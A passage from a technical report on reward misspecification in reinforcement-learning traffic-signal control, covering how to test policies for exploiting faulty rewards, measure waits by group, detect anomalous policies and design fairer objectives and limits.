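Making the policy more short-sighted has worked better, though only modestly. Karwowski and colleagues found smaller falls with lower discount factors, but the discount factor explained only about 1% of the variation. *MONA* (2025) tested a grid world where the exploit was to block a camera with boxes. The more boxes this took, the further ahead the policy could plan without learning the exploit. But a policy can neglect a side street without planning ahead, and a low discount factor can itself cause this neglect, as with the lone car that never gets a green light.

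## Testing a policy for exploitation, before and after it enters service

The lone car that never gets a green light is a good test case because a designer can find the fault before training, by scoring two outcomes by hand.

### Ranking outcomes before training

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. In the most useful check, the designer takes two trajectories (complete records of a run) that any sensible person would rank the same way, adds up the reward along each, and sees whether the totals match that ranking. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate both totals, the car that crashed scored higher.

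For a traffic signal, the designer can compare letting a lone side-street car through at once with keeping it at the red light for an hour. The reward is minus one per waiting car per second, as in the earlier example.

| Outcome | Total penalty, no discounting | Total penalty, γ = 0.99 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the car at once | 225 | 169 |
| Leave it for an hour | 3,600 | 100 |

The reward ranks the two outcomes correctly without discounting but wrongly with it. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out because they treat it as part of the training method rather than the task. That is reasonable for judging the reward alone, but the policy will maximise the discounted sum, so a builder should repeat the check with the γ used in training.

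A correct ranking can still hide a bad exchange rate. To find the exchange rate, Knox and colleagues take three outcomes, A worse than B and B worse than C, and solve for the probability p at which a gamble between C and A scores the same as B for certain:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A),

where G is the total reward. Suppose staying parked scores 0, completing a 10 km trip scores 10 and crashing halfway scores −90. Then p is 0.9, so the reward favours driving whenever fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash, or one crash per 95 km. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as those drivers have. (One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

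The same idea works for waiting times. The next table shows how many 100-second waits lower the return as much as one ten-minute wait does. It uses the rewards from the section on measuring waiting, with five-second steps and γ = 0.99 per step.

| Reward | 100-second waits equal to one ten-minute wait |
|---|---|
| Plain penalty for standing time | 3.8 |
| Difference reward, 100 s window | 6.6 |
| Difference reward, 1,000 s window | 18.4 |

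City officials can decide, without knowing the mathematics, whether it is better to hold ten drivers for 100 seconds each or one driver for ten minutes. If they would rather hold the ten, only the last reward ranks the two outcomes the same way.

Several of the remaining checks reveal only possible faults. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving instead of a result, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. This removes only the faults that appear in those trial runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train for longer with the final reward than they did during the trials. Longer training exposed the fault in one of the Riverraid proxies, so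 the final policy needs testing from scratch.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards in autonomous driving, and it describes some of these checks as impractical to do by hand in such a complex field. A single wrong ranking proves that a reward is faulty, but correct rankings cannot prove that it is sound, because a designer can only score the trajectories that come to mind.

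### Waits by road, user and hour

A policy that games its reward scores well on that reward, so evaluators need other measures. They also need to calculate those measures separately for each group, as a hypothetical hour of traffic at one junction shows.

| Group | Users per hour | Mean wait, fixed timer | Mean wait, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road drivers | 1,000 | 30 s | 22 s |
| Pedestrians | 92 | 35 s | 35 s |
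| Side-street drivers | 8 | 40 s | 120 s |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 30.5 s | 23.8 s |

The overall mean falls by 22% while side-street drivers wait three times as long. The overall 99th percentile can also hide this, because it doesn't reflect how long the longest 1% of waits are. Here that is 11 waits, which can include those of all eight side-street drivers. Maximum starvation time, the measure from the mixed-traffic study, would show the change because it is calculated separately for each approach. Each group's results also need to include its unserved demand, including vehicles that never entered, or a street whose drivers can't get in will appear to have little traffic.

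Groups with few road users need longer tests. If the standard deviation of individual waits is about equal to their mean, the 80-second difference for the side street has a standard error of 45 seconds after one simulated hour under each controller, which is too large for a firm conclusion. After ten hours the standard error is 14 seconds. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Four roads, three types of user and six periods of the day make 72 groups, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag three or four of them even if nothing had changed. It helps to set the acceptable wait for each group in advance and to rerun the test for any flagged group with fresh random traffic.

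Published results often can't be split this way. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) evaluates signal control mainly by the mean waiting time of all vehicles in the network, averaged over time, and also considers completed trips per hour. Both figures could improve in the example above. Even splitting results by junction can change which method looks best. *Evaluation of Traffic Signals for Daily Traffic Pattern* (2025) compared three methods at six junctions. A dynamic method gave the shortest wait per vehicle at three of them, fixed timing at two and reinforcement learning at one. A single average over the six junctions would have shown only one method as best. The learned method had only an hour of traffic counts to train on, so these results are weak evidence about learned control in general.

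*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports waiting times for pedestrians and vehicles separately, in simulated traffic on a street with mid-block crossings. At normal demand, the learned policy cut the average wait from 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.1 for pedestrians, and from 31.3 to 20.8 for vehicles. Neither group's gain came at the other's expense, though waits at a single crossing could still be long. The learned policy also changed the lights more than five times as often as the fixed-time signals, a side effect that waiting times alone would not reveal.

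A fairness score needs the same scrutiny as a reward. In *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for how well traffic policies carry over to new conditions, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) scored unfairness as the largest difference between approaches in the number of vehicles served so far. They counted only approaches with vehicles waiting. They found that a policy that gridlocked the junction scored better than a fair one, because it served every approach equally badly. They fixed the objective by adding a penalty for waiting but kept the fairness measure. That measure has another weakness, which can be shown with invented figures for a junction where 900 cars arrive on the main road and 20 on the side street.

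| Controller | Served, main road | Served, side street | Difference in vehicles | Difference in share served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both roads | 900 | 20 | 880 | 0 points |
| Never serves the side street | 900 | 0 | 900 | 100 points |
| Gridlock | 5 | 4 | 1 | 19 points |

The difference between the two roads in the number of vehicles that get through is almost the same under good service as under starvation, because the main road has more traffic. Comparing the share of each road's arrivals that got through ranks the three controllers sensibly.

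### Comparing behaviour with a trusted policy

Sometimes nobody can measure the true reward often enough to judge a policy by results. Pan and colleagues asked whether a comparison with a trusted policy could reveal a problem anyway. They trained policies of several sizes on five faulty rewards, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic from its true reward, leaving out the ambiguous cases. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks with acceptable results. An *anomaly detector* then had to tell the two kinds apart from their behaviour alone:

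1. Run the unknown policy, five times in the traffic simulator or 32 times in the epidemic one.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the epidemic, take the situation that the unknown policy has reached. Work out how likely each of the two policies is to choose each possible action there.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one anomaly score for the policy, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

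Pan and colleagues used two distances. Write P and Q for the probabilities under the two policies and M for the average of P and Q. Then

Jensen-Shannon distance = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)².

Suppose a car is waiting on the side street, and the trusted policy would give it a green light with probability 0.5 and the unknown policy would with probability 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon distance is then 0.10 and the Hellinger distance is 0.11. Both are zero when the policies agree completely, and their maximum values are 0.69 and 1 respectively.

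The researchers judged each anomaly detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
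|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task. In the third row, which includes the car that stops on the ramp, both mean distances did little better than guessing.

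The samples are tiny. The epidemic task has 6 × 7 = 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, and the anomaly detector ordered 19 of them correctly (45.2%). The best result, 88.9%, is 24 of 27 pairs, from a task with only three acceptable policies. Differences of a few points are therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 45.2% and 88.1% on the same policies is probably real.

Pan and colleagues do not explain why the anomaly detectors did well on different tasks, but the way the detectors combine distances suggests a reason. In an invented example, a car is waiting on the side street in 2% of the sampled situations.

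| Unknown policy | Distance, no side-street car | Distance, side-street car waiting | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with slightly different timing | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.01 |
| Neglects the side street | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.595 |

The mean makes the harmless policy look three times as suspicious as the neglectful one, because the neglect shows in few situations. The range ranks them correctly. The epidemic result fits this pattern, since the larger networks differed mainly in imposing restrictions earlier, which may have affected only a few days of each run. The range would fail on a policy that does harm through small, steady differences, such as a main-road green that is a little too long in every cycle.

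Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one has more basic limits. The distance between them does not show which is better, so a policy that is much better than the trusted one looks as anomalous as one that is much worse. The unknown policy may also reach situations that were absent from the trusted policy's training, such as a car already stopped on the ramp, where the trusted policy's choices may be no guide to good behaviour.

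AUROC also doesn't provide the threshold an operator would need to decide whether to approve a single policy. Pan and colleagues report a second measure, the highest F-1 score over all thresholds. F-1 combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that get flagged. On the first task, all three anomaly detectors reach 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

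With scores like these, the method is better at finding situations to inspect than at passing or failing a policy. A builder can sort the sampled situations by distance and inspect the largest disagreements. If both controllers are deterministic, each distance is either zero or the maximum, and the mean reduces to the share of decisions on which they disagree. A fixed timer disagrees with almost any controller that responds to traffic, so a vehicle-actuated signal is a better choice of trusted policy for this test. Pan and colleagues also warn against using the anomaly score in training without safeguards, since the policy would then be optimised against the score and could learn behaviour that the score misses.

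### Rare traffic and runs that look too good

Random test traffic seldom contains the situations where neglect is worst. If a pattern turns up once in 200 hours, a test of 100 simulated hours has only a 39% chance of including it. Even 300 hours without a failure leave room for a failure rate of up to 1% an hour, at the usual 95% confidence. Writing the rare patterns by hand takes less time. For a junction they would include:

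- one car on the side street, with nobody behind it for twenty minutes and steady traffic on the main road
- two side-street cars two minutes apart
- a queue that outgrows the loop detectors
- a pedestrian who presses the button at the height of the rush hour
- a side-street detector that reads zero all day.

Each pattern needs testing in both light and heavy main-road traffic, because the delay caused by stopping that traffic determines whether the policy serves a lone driver.

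The next step is to watch the runs with the highest proxy scores. In the earlier example of the three ramp behaviours, the car stopped on the ramp in 2% of runs, and those runs scored highest. Out of 500 runs, the ten highest-scoring would all show the fault, whereas ten runs chosen at random would have an 18% chance of including it.

At a traffic signal, the highest scores usually come from light traffic, so it is better to run the trusted policy on identical arrivals and rank the runs by how far the trained policy beats it. This method finds only faults that raise the proxy. Some of the policies that Pan and colleagues studied became worse while their proxy scores stayed about the same, so it is also worth inspecting the runs with the longest individual waits.

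A check from Knox and colleagues helps to establish why a run looks wrong. The tester changes the record just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scores both versions with the training reward. Suppose a side-street driver waited six minutes. The tester restarts the simulation from the driver's arrival, forces one 15-second side-street green and then returns control to the policy. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. If the edited run scores higher, the policy missed a better option, which suggests poor training.

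### How far simulated results carry over

A policy that passes every test in one simulator may still behave badly under different conditions. For *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in the CityFlow simulator and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. When only the simulator changed, average travel times differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, such as what the sensors could detect, how quickly the lights responded or how people drove.

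Slow signal response did the most damage. Many real signals show a countdown, so a requested change takes effect only when the countdown ends. The policies made a decision every 10 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, two earlier requests were always pending and the queue might have changed before its light turned green. The table gives average travel times at three single junctions. The learned policy is DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. Delayed-Q is a version of DQN that predicts the traffic at the time its request will take effect.

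| Junction | DQN, no delay (training simulator) | DQN, 20 s delay | Delayed-Q, 20 s delay | MaxPressure, 20 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 143 s | 516 s | 167 s | 567 s |
| Bullhead City | 118 s | 2,171 s | 139 s | 280 s |
| Cologne | 42 s | 188 s | 58 s | 193 s |

MaxPressure, the hand-written rule, also performed worse under the delay, so the weakness isn't limited to learned policies. Training with the delay was not enough to overcome it. In Tempe, a policy trained with the delay but acting on current traffic was only 7 seconds better than one with no preparation. The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with caution, because the study used one random seed, and in Bullhead City a 60-second delay did less than half as much damage as a 20-second one. The Delayed-Q figures are also inflated because they average the five best of up to 100 evaluations.

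Limited sensors produced equally uneven results. When the controllers in Bullhead City could detect vehicles only within 100 metres of the stop line, DQN's average travel time rose to 2,333 seconds, compared with 131 seconds for PressLight, another learned controller, and 183 for a fixed timer, which needs no sensors. A good result for one learned controller therefore does not show that another will perform well.

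Broken sensors matter particularly on small roads, because a detector stuck at zero hides a waiting driver from the policy. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which a quarter reported no data and the rest were missing 29% of their measurements on average. In their own tests, sensor failure typically raised average travel time less than other sensor problems did. This comparison may understate the harm from sensor failure, because long waits on one side street hardly change the average.

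*Sim2Signal* uses the same traffic demand in both simulators, so it doesn't test rare demand. It also has no pedestrians and measures transfer mainly by average travel time. It is strong evidence that a policy can fail badly when one condition changes, but it can't show who would be worse off on a real street.

### Watching the policy in service

An operator can start by feeding live sensor data to the trained policy while the old controller still runs the lights. The log then shows where the two would have disagreed, but not how the new policy would have affected drivers. Measuring that requires letting the new policy control the signal, at first for limited periods and with an enforced maximum red time. Alternating the two controllers by day or by week gives a fairer comparison than measuring before and after a single switch, because demand changes with the seasons.

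Monitoring should measure waits for the same groups as the simulated evaluation. In the example with 1,100 users an hour, the tripled wait on the side street adds only 0.6 seconds to the overall mean, too little to distinguish from ordinary day-to-day variation. An alarm on the longest current wait at each approach would detect the longer wait on the first morning. The alarm should use a camera or another source independent of the policy's sensors, since the policy may be relying on a gap in what those sensors record.

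Counts of interventions are harder to interpret. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who takes over readily can lower this figure while preventing collisions, so the figure is more informative alongside miles per collision. Similarly, few manual overrides at a traffic signal may mean that the signal works well or that nobody is watching it, and complaints from residents can help distinguish between the two.

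All the evidence from *Sim2Signal* and the pedestrian study comes from simulations. To find out how a learned signal affects its small roads, a city needs a field trial that reports waits by road, user type and time of day, for both the new controller and the old one. Average delay alone would not show this, however much it improved.

People also adapt to a signal. Drivers who learn that the side street never gets a green light will take another route, and the side street's figures will then improve because fewer people use it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a form of documentation that allows for such feedback. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what they assumed, and they update it while the system is in use. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to state what evidence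 would challenge their assumptions, which earlier forms of documentation such as model cards do not ask for. Entries for a traffic signal might look like this:

| Design choice | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves out pedestrians | The longest red protects them | A push-button log shows a wait above 90 s |
| Sensors cover the last 50 m | Side-street queues stay shorter | A camera counts more cars than the sensors do |
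| γ is 0.99 per five-second step | The policy serves a lone car | A lone driver waits more than two minutes |
| The reward counts vehicles equally | Few buses use the side street | A new bus route opens |

Each entry needs someone who checks the evidence on a set date and has the authority to put the old controller back.

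## Rewriting the objective so that long waits count

When tests show that a policy neglects a small road, its designers can change the reward, restrict the policy's actions, or do both. The mildest change is to keep summing over all drivers but give long waits more weight.

### Squared waits

Waits of 10, 10 and 100 seconds have the same mean as three waits of 40 seconds, so a reward based on the average treats them as equally good. Their sums of squares differ:

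10² + 10² + 100² = 10,200

40² + 40² + 40² = 4,800

Lift control was an early use of squared waits. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto (1995) trained a team of policies, one per lift car, to minimise the sum of squared waits, which tends to keep waits short while encouraging fair service. In simulation, the policies beat the best hand-written rules that Crites and Barto knew of. Another common objective for lifts is the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds, but like any deadline score, it doesn't penalise further delay once someone has passed the limit.

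Training needs a reward at every step, and a driver's full wait is unknown until it ends. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* solves this with a running penalty. In each step, a vehicle that has waited d steps so far costs

1 + α(2d − 1).

Over a wait of w steps, the odd numbers 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2w − 1) add up to w², so the vehicle's total penalty is w + αw². With α = 0, the penalty is just the waiting time, and a larger α makes long waits count for more. At one simulated junction, training with α = 2 gave much lower 95th-percentile and maximum waits than training with α = 0.

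Squaring the waits also changes the result in the earlier case, where the controller held one side-street driver for two minutes until a second arrived. Holding that driver lowered the total wait, but it adds 14,400 to the sum of squares. Avoiding another stop on the main road removes only 2,250, because none of the 30 drivers there would lose more than 15 seconds.

Squaring the waits also gives a green to the lone driver whom discounting left at the red light forever. With the same discount factor of 0.99 per second, never serving that driver adds a penalty of 19,900, while stopping the main road adds about 1,740. Postponing the stop by a second reduces the penalty for stopping the main road by about 17, but from the tenth second on, the driver's wait adds more than that. The policy therefore gives the driver a green after about nine seconds.

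Squaring each wait reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because small savings for many drivers can still outweigh a long wait for one. If a policy cuts the wait of 1,000 main-road drivers from 30 seconds to 29, the sum of squares falls by 59,000. One side-street driver's wait could then rise from 40 seconds to 246 before the total got worse. Without squaring, it could rise to 1,040 seconds.

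Squaring waits also creates a new way to game the reward. If the waiting clock restarts whenever a vehicle moves, rolling a queue forward every ten seconds turns one wait of 100 seconds into ten waits of 10 seconds. The unsquared total is 100 either way, but the squared penalty falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The penalty therefore needs to use each vehicle's total waiting time, which must never reset. Counting only the waiting within the last 100 seconds doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty per second stops growing once a vehicle has waited for that whole period.

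### Steeper penalties

A reward can also punish long waits much more steeply than a square does. Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoR*, trained one policy to choose where pedestrian crossings should go along a 750-metre street on a US university campus, and another to run the signals. At the junction and at each crossing, the program multiplies the longest current wait by the length of the queue, separately for vehicles and pedestrians. It then scales the products and combines those from the crossings, which leaves four terms:

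reward = −(e^(Q₁/2) + e^(Q₂/2) + e^(Q₃/2) + e^(Q₄/2)).

Poudel and colleagues tested the exponential term by keeping the crossings fixed and training the signal policy on three rewards. The baseline reward used the product of longest wait and queue, with no further penalty. The table shows how waits under the other two rewards compared with this baseline.

| Measure | Linear penalty | Exponential penalty |
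|---|---|---|
| Total wait, vehicles | −50.3% | −54.6% |
| Total wait, pedestrians | −5.9% | −15.1% |
| Longest wait, vehicles | −21.6% | −31.8% |
| Longest wait, pedestrians | −1.0% | −17.8% |

Pedestrians gained most from the exponential reward, and total waiting time fell along with the longest waits. But the experiment covers only one street, and because all three rewards already included the longest wait, it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on average waiting.

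Multiplying the longest wait by the queue length gives little protection to someone waiting alone. One pedestrian who has waited 100 seconds adds as much to the objective as a group of ten in which the longest wait is ten seconds.

Another drawback of the exponential is that it quickly produces enormous numbers, so Poudel and colleagues cut the reward off at −2,500. With their scaling, a single pedestrian waiting at a mid-block crossing brings the reward to that floor after about 156 seconds, and a group of five does so after about 31. While the reward is at the floor, helping anyone else on the street does not raise it. Pedestrians waited 1.3 seconds on average under their trained policy, so the reward probably seldom came near the floor. Anyone who copies the reward for a busier street should check how often it reaches the floor there.

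### Weights that depend on rank

Instead of bending the penalty for each wait, a designer can sort the waits and give the longest the most weight. The *generalised Gini index* does this. With waits v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, sorted from longest to shortest, it is

G = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …, where w₁ > w₂ > w₃ > …

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, waits of 100, 10 and 10 seconds give an index of 64, while three waits of 40 seconds give 40. The index is close to the average wait when the weights are nearly equal, and close to the longest wait when w₁ is close to 1.

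*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* derives the index's form from three principles. Swapping two people's waits should not change the score. Shifting some waiting from a person who waits longer to one who waits less should improve the score, provided the second person does not end up waiting longer than the first. Shortening anyone's wait should also improve it. An objective based only on the longest wait violates the third principle, because it gives the same score to waits of 100, 90 and 90 seconds as to waits of 100, 10 and 10.

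The eight-lane experiment described earlier, in which fairer treatment raised the average wait by 1.5%, used this index. It applied the index to each lane's expected wait, so a lane's average can hide one driver's long wait, and two lanes that take turns being starved for an hour count as equal. The index is also harder to optimise than a sum, because standard training methods rely on adding up one reward per step. The experiment's adapted method optimised it only approximately.

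Rank can apply to individual vehicles too. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained signals that give buses priority, and added a penalty to protect other traffic:

0.25 × max(0, mean delay of the worst-delayed 10% − 120 s).

This penalty is too weak to have much effect. Suppose 40 cars are in view and the four longest delays average 200 seconds. Those four already contribute 800 to the sum of delays in the reward, and the extra term adds only 20.

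Another approach is to guarantee each road a share of the traffic that gets through. The second reward in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* divides the number of vehicles served in each direction by that direction's weight and penalises the size of the running difference between the two results. It updates the difference only while both directions have traffic nearby. In a test with surges on the minor road, this fairness term was meant to protect the main road. It kept the flow there steady and shortened average waits on both roads compared with two hand-written rules.

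A guaranteed share does not limit how long anyone waits. If the weights are proportional to flows of 1,000 cars an hour on the main road and 20 on the side street, the side street's share is one car for every 50 on the main road, or one every three minutes.

### Counting people instead of vehicles

Zhang and colleagues, whose review found that almost no rewards included pedestrians, built a controller whose reward does. The reward is minus the number of people delayed at each moment, counting everyone in a car or bus moving below 5 km/h and everyone waiting to cross, each with a weight of 1. They tested the controller on a simulated corridor of three junctions in Melbourne, running each of seven traffic scenarios 20 times.

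The controller had the lowest total delay per person in every scenario. Its lead over the next-best controller, excluding a variant of its own design, ranged from 3% near saturation to 20% in the scenario without pedestrians. But in all six scenarios with pedestrians, at least one other controller gave them shorter waits. In off-peak traffic, pedestrians waited 77 seconds on average, compared with 46 under the controller that served them best. That controller delayed vehicles by 156 seconds, compared with 98.

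The clearest evidence of this reward's effect comes from an experiment on the controller's design. Zhang and colleagues compared their full version, which splits the decision into smaller parts and is easier to train, with a version that chooses all the signal timings as one combined action.

| Traffic | Total delay, all people | Mean delay per vehicle | Mean wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
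| Off-peak | −16% | 130 → 98 s | 51 → 77 s |
| Rush hour | −30% | 281 → 134 s | 55 → 72 s |
| Morning school run | −47% | 234 → 111 s | 60 → 78 s |

The stronger version improved the score substantially, but pedestrians waited 31% to 51% longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to many more people being in vehicles than on foot. Counting people includes pedestrians, but the larger group still outweighs the smaller one. The reward is also linear in time, so long waits get no extra weight.

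### A limit that sets its own weight

All the objectives so far need someone to choose a weight or an exponent without knowing what waits it will produce. *Constrained training* starts from the wait instead. The designer states a limit, such as a mean side-street wait of at most 45 seconds, and the training procedure finds the weight that achieves it. The weight, λ, is known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the policy minimises

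total waiting + λ × (side-street waiting − 45 s per side-street driver).

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set λ to zero and train a policy.
2. Measure the mean side-street wait.
3. If it is above 45 seconds, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Train again with the new λ, and repeat until the wait settles at the limit or λ reaches zero.

Programs usually adjust λ during a single training run instead of restarting training after each change. The next table shows the procedure applied to the smooth-flow side-street example, with λ rising by 0.1 for each second of excess.

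| Round | λ | Mean wait, side street | Mean wait, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 116 s | 4.7 s |
| 2 | 7.1 | 41 s | 7.6 s |
| 3 | 6.7 | 42 s | 7.4 s |
| 4 | 6.4 | 43 s | 7.3 s |
| Eventually | 5.7 | 45 s | 7.0 s |

The final λ means that a second of side-street waiting has to count 6.7 times as much as a second on the main road. Relaxing the limit so that side-street drivers wait one second longer would save main-road drivers 6.7 seconds in total. City officials can judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile more easily than they can choose an exponent.

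The main road in the example can't sustain stops less than 75 seconds apart, so no policy can achieve a mean side-street wait of 30 seconds. If that were the limit, λ would rise forever and the policy would end up neglecting the main road. Capping λ helps, and designers can treat reaching the cap as a sign that the limit needs revising.

Training also doesn't reward the policy for doing better than the limit if that delays anyone else. A limit of 45 seconds on the mean wait allows nine drivers to wait for no time and a tenth driver to wait 450 seconds. A limit on the share of drivers who wait more than two minutes would prevent that, but, like any deadline score, it ignores how much longer than two minutes those drivers wait. Training also meets the limit only on average over the simulated traffic, so short waits on quiet nights can offset violations in the rush hour unless each period has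 its own limit.

There is little evidence from traffic signals. Zhang and colleagues describe one such controller, by Satheesh and Powell (2025), which uses a learned estimate to steady the changes in λ. They summarise its results as better traffic flow with fewer violations. Some violations therefore remain, so a weight in the reward is not enough for a limit that must hold every time.

### Limits outside the policy's control

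A separate program between the policy and the lights can enforce a limit regardless of what the policy has learned. In the bus-priority study, the policy requests a phase (a set of movements that get green together) every four seconds. The program enforces a minimum green of 20 seconds and a maximum of 50, and blocks any request that breaks these rules.

Such a limit can add little to the mean wait. In the smooth-flow example, requiring a side-street green at least every 120 seconds raises the mean wait from 4.7 to 5.8 seconds. In light traffic it adds nothing, because the best interval is already shorter than 120 seconds. The limit should also be active during training, so that the policy learns to plan for it.

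But limiting how long each green lasts does not limit how long a phase can wait for its next one. At a junction with four phases, a policy that can choose their order could alternate between two of them and never serve the others, even if no green lasts more than 50 seconds. If the phases must come in a fixed order, each with a 3-second yellow, no phase waits more than 162 seconds for green. The Melbourne controller runs its four phases in a fixed order, with a minimum green of 10 seconds and at most 70 seconds for each pair of phases, so no phase waits more than about 130 seconds.

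Limiting how long a signal can stay red doesn't limit how long drivers wait, because a short green may not clear the queue. If a side street gets seven seconds of green every two minutes, three or four cars get through each time. If five arrive in each interval, the queue keeps growing even though the signal obeys every rule. Preventing this requires a longer green when the queue is long, or an alarm on the longest wait. A policy that obeys the limits can also still perform badly. At one Chicago junction in the bus-priority study, other vehicles' mean delay was between 81 and 283 seconds, depending on how much priority buses had, compared with 70 seconds under a fixed timer.

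### Who chooses the numbers

Someone still has to choose the exponent, the rank weights or the 45-second limit, and that choice is a value judgement as much as a technical one. Using the average is also a value judgement, because it gives every second the same weight regardless of who is waiting or how long they have already waited. A limit in seconds at least lets residents see what the city has chosen and check it with a stopwatch.

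Adam and Schmidtner trained one policy for each junction that takes the weight on buses as an input, so operators can change the weight from one hour to the next without retraining. The table shows two of their 13 simulated junctions, with delays averaged over ten runs.

| Junction | Weight on buses | Mean delay, buses | Mean delay, other vehicles | Mean delay, worst-delayed 10% of other vehicles |
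|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.3 | 16.6 s | 10.1 s | 57.9 s |
| New York | 0.7 | 11.3 s | 12.3 s | 61.5 s |
| Chicago | 0.3 | 36.4 s | 57.4 s | 165.0 s |
| Chicago | 0.7 | 32.9 s | 65.3 s | 198.0 s |

In New York, the higher weight saved buses five seconds and added less than four seconds to the longest delays of other vehicles. In Chicago, it saved buses 3.5 seconds, which is within the variation between runs, and added 33 seconds to the longest delays. That raised them to 198 seconds, still well below the 295 under the fixed timer. The same weight can therefore be reasonable at one junction and a poor choice at another. Adam and Schmidtner advise operators to keep the weight within bounds, watch the longest delays and return to an earlier setting if those delays pass a threshold.

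### Fairness without learning

A city that only wants to prevent long waits on side streets may not need a learned policy. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) separately tested two changes to an imitation of SCOOT and SCATS, conventional systems that together control more than 60,000 junctions. Both systems use fixed rules to adjust green times according to how fully traffic uses each green.

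The first adds a waiting term to the rule that lengthens the busiest phase's green:

change in green ∝ α × (difference in use of green) − (1 − α) × (e^N − 1),

where N is the largest accumulated wait on the opposing approaches. The second change ends a green early when a car has just arrived at a red light and faces a long wait. It moves a fixed number of seconds to that car's phase and pays them back in the next cycle.

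Anyone can check such a rule on paper, which is an advantage over a neural network. As printed, the first rule never shortens a green, because another part of the formula keeps the green at its current length or longer, so the waiting term can only stop it from growing. If N is in seconds, e^N becomes so large after a few seconds of waiting that the term acts as an on-off switch, unless α is extremely close to 1.

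Riehl and colleagues ran each controller 20 times in a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany.

| Controller | Mean delay | Longest delay | Vehicles served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of SCOOT and SCATS | 127 s | 878 s | 12,135 |
| With the waiting term | 114 s | 852 s | 12,470 |
| With early ending of greens | 129 s | 808 s | 12,191 |
| MaxPressure | 145 s | 1,247 s | 10,438 |

A second table in the paper contradicts these figures, which show the waiting term helping everyone. It splits drivers by where they started, and the waiting term raises the mean delay of both groups, from 135 to 143 seconds for the main road and from 141 to 144 for side roads. An overall mean of 114 seconds is impossible if both groups average more than 140. The second table also shows longer maximum delays with early ending, above 1,000 seconds for both groups compared with about 650 without it.

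The study therefore shows that waiting time is simple to add to a conventional controller, but not whether adding it helps side-street drivers. The code is public, so a city can rerun the comparison. If the gains can be reproduced, the modified rule would be a good trusted policy, because it already takes waiting into account.

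## Correcting the reward from human judgements

All the changes to the objective described so far require someone to know what the reward leaves out. People who couldn't write the missing term can often still recognise bad behaviour, and designers can use these judgements to correct the reward.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind, not as a definition that holds everywhere. *Inverse reward design* works backwards from the written proxy to the true rewards that could lie behind it:

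P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × V(w)) / Z(w).

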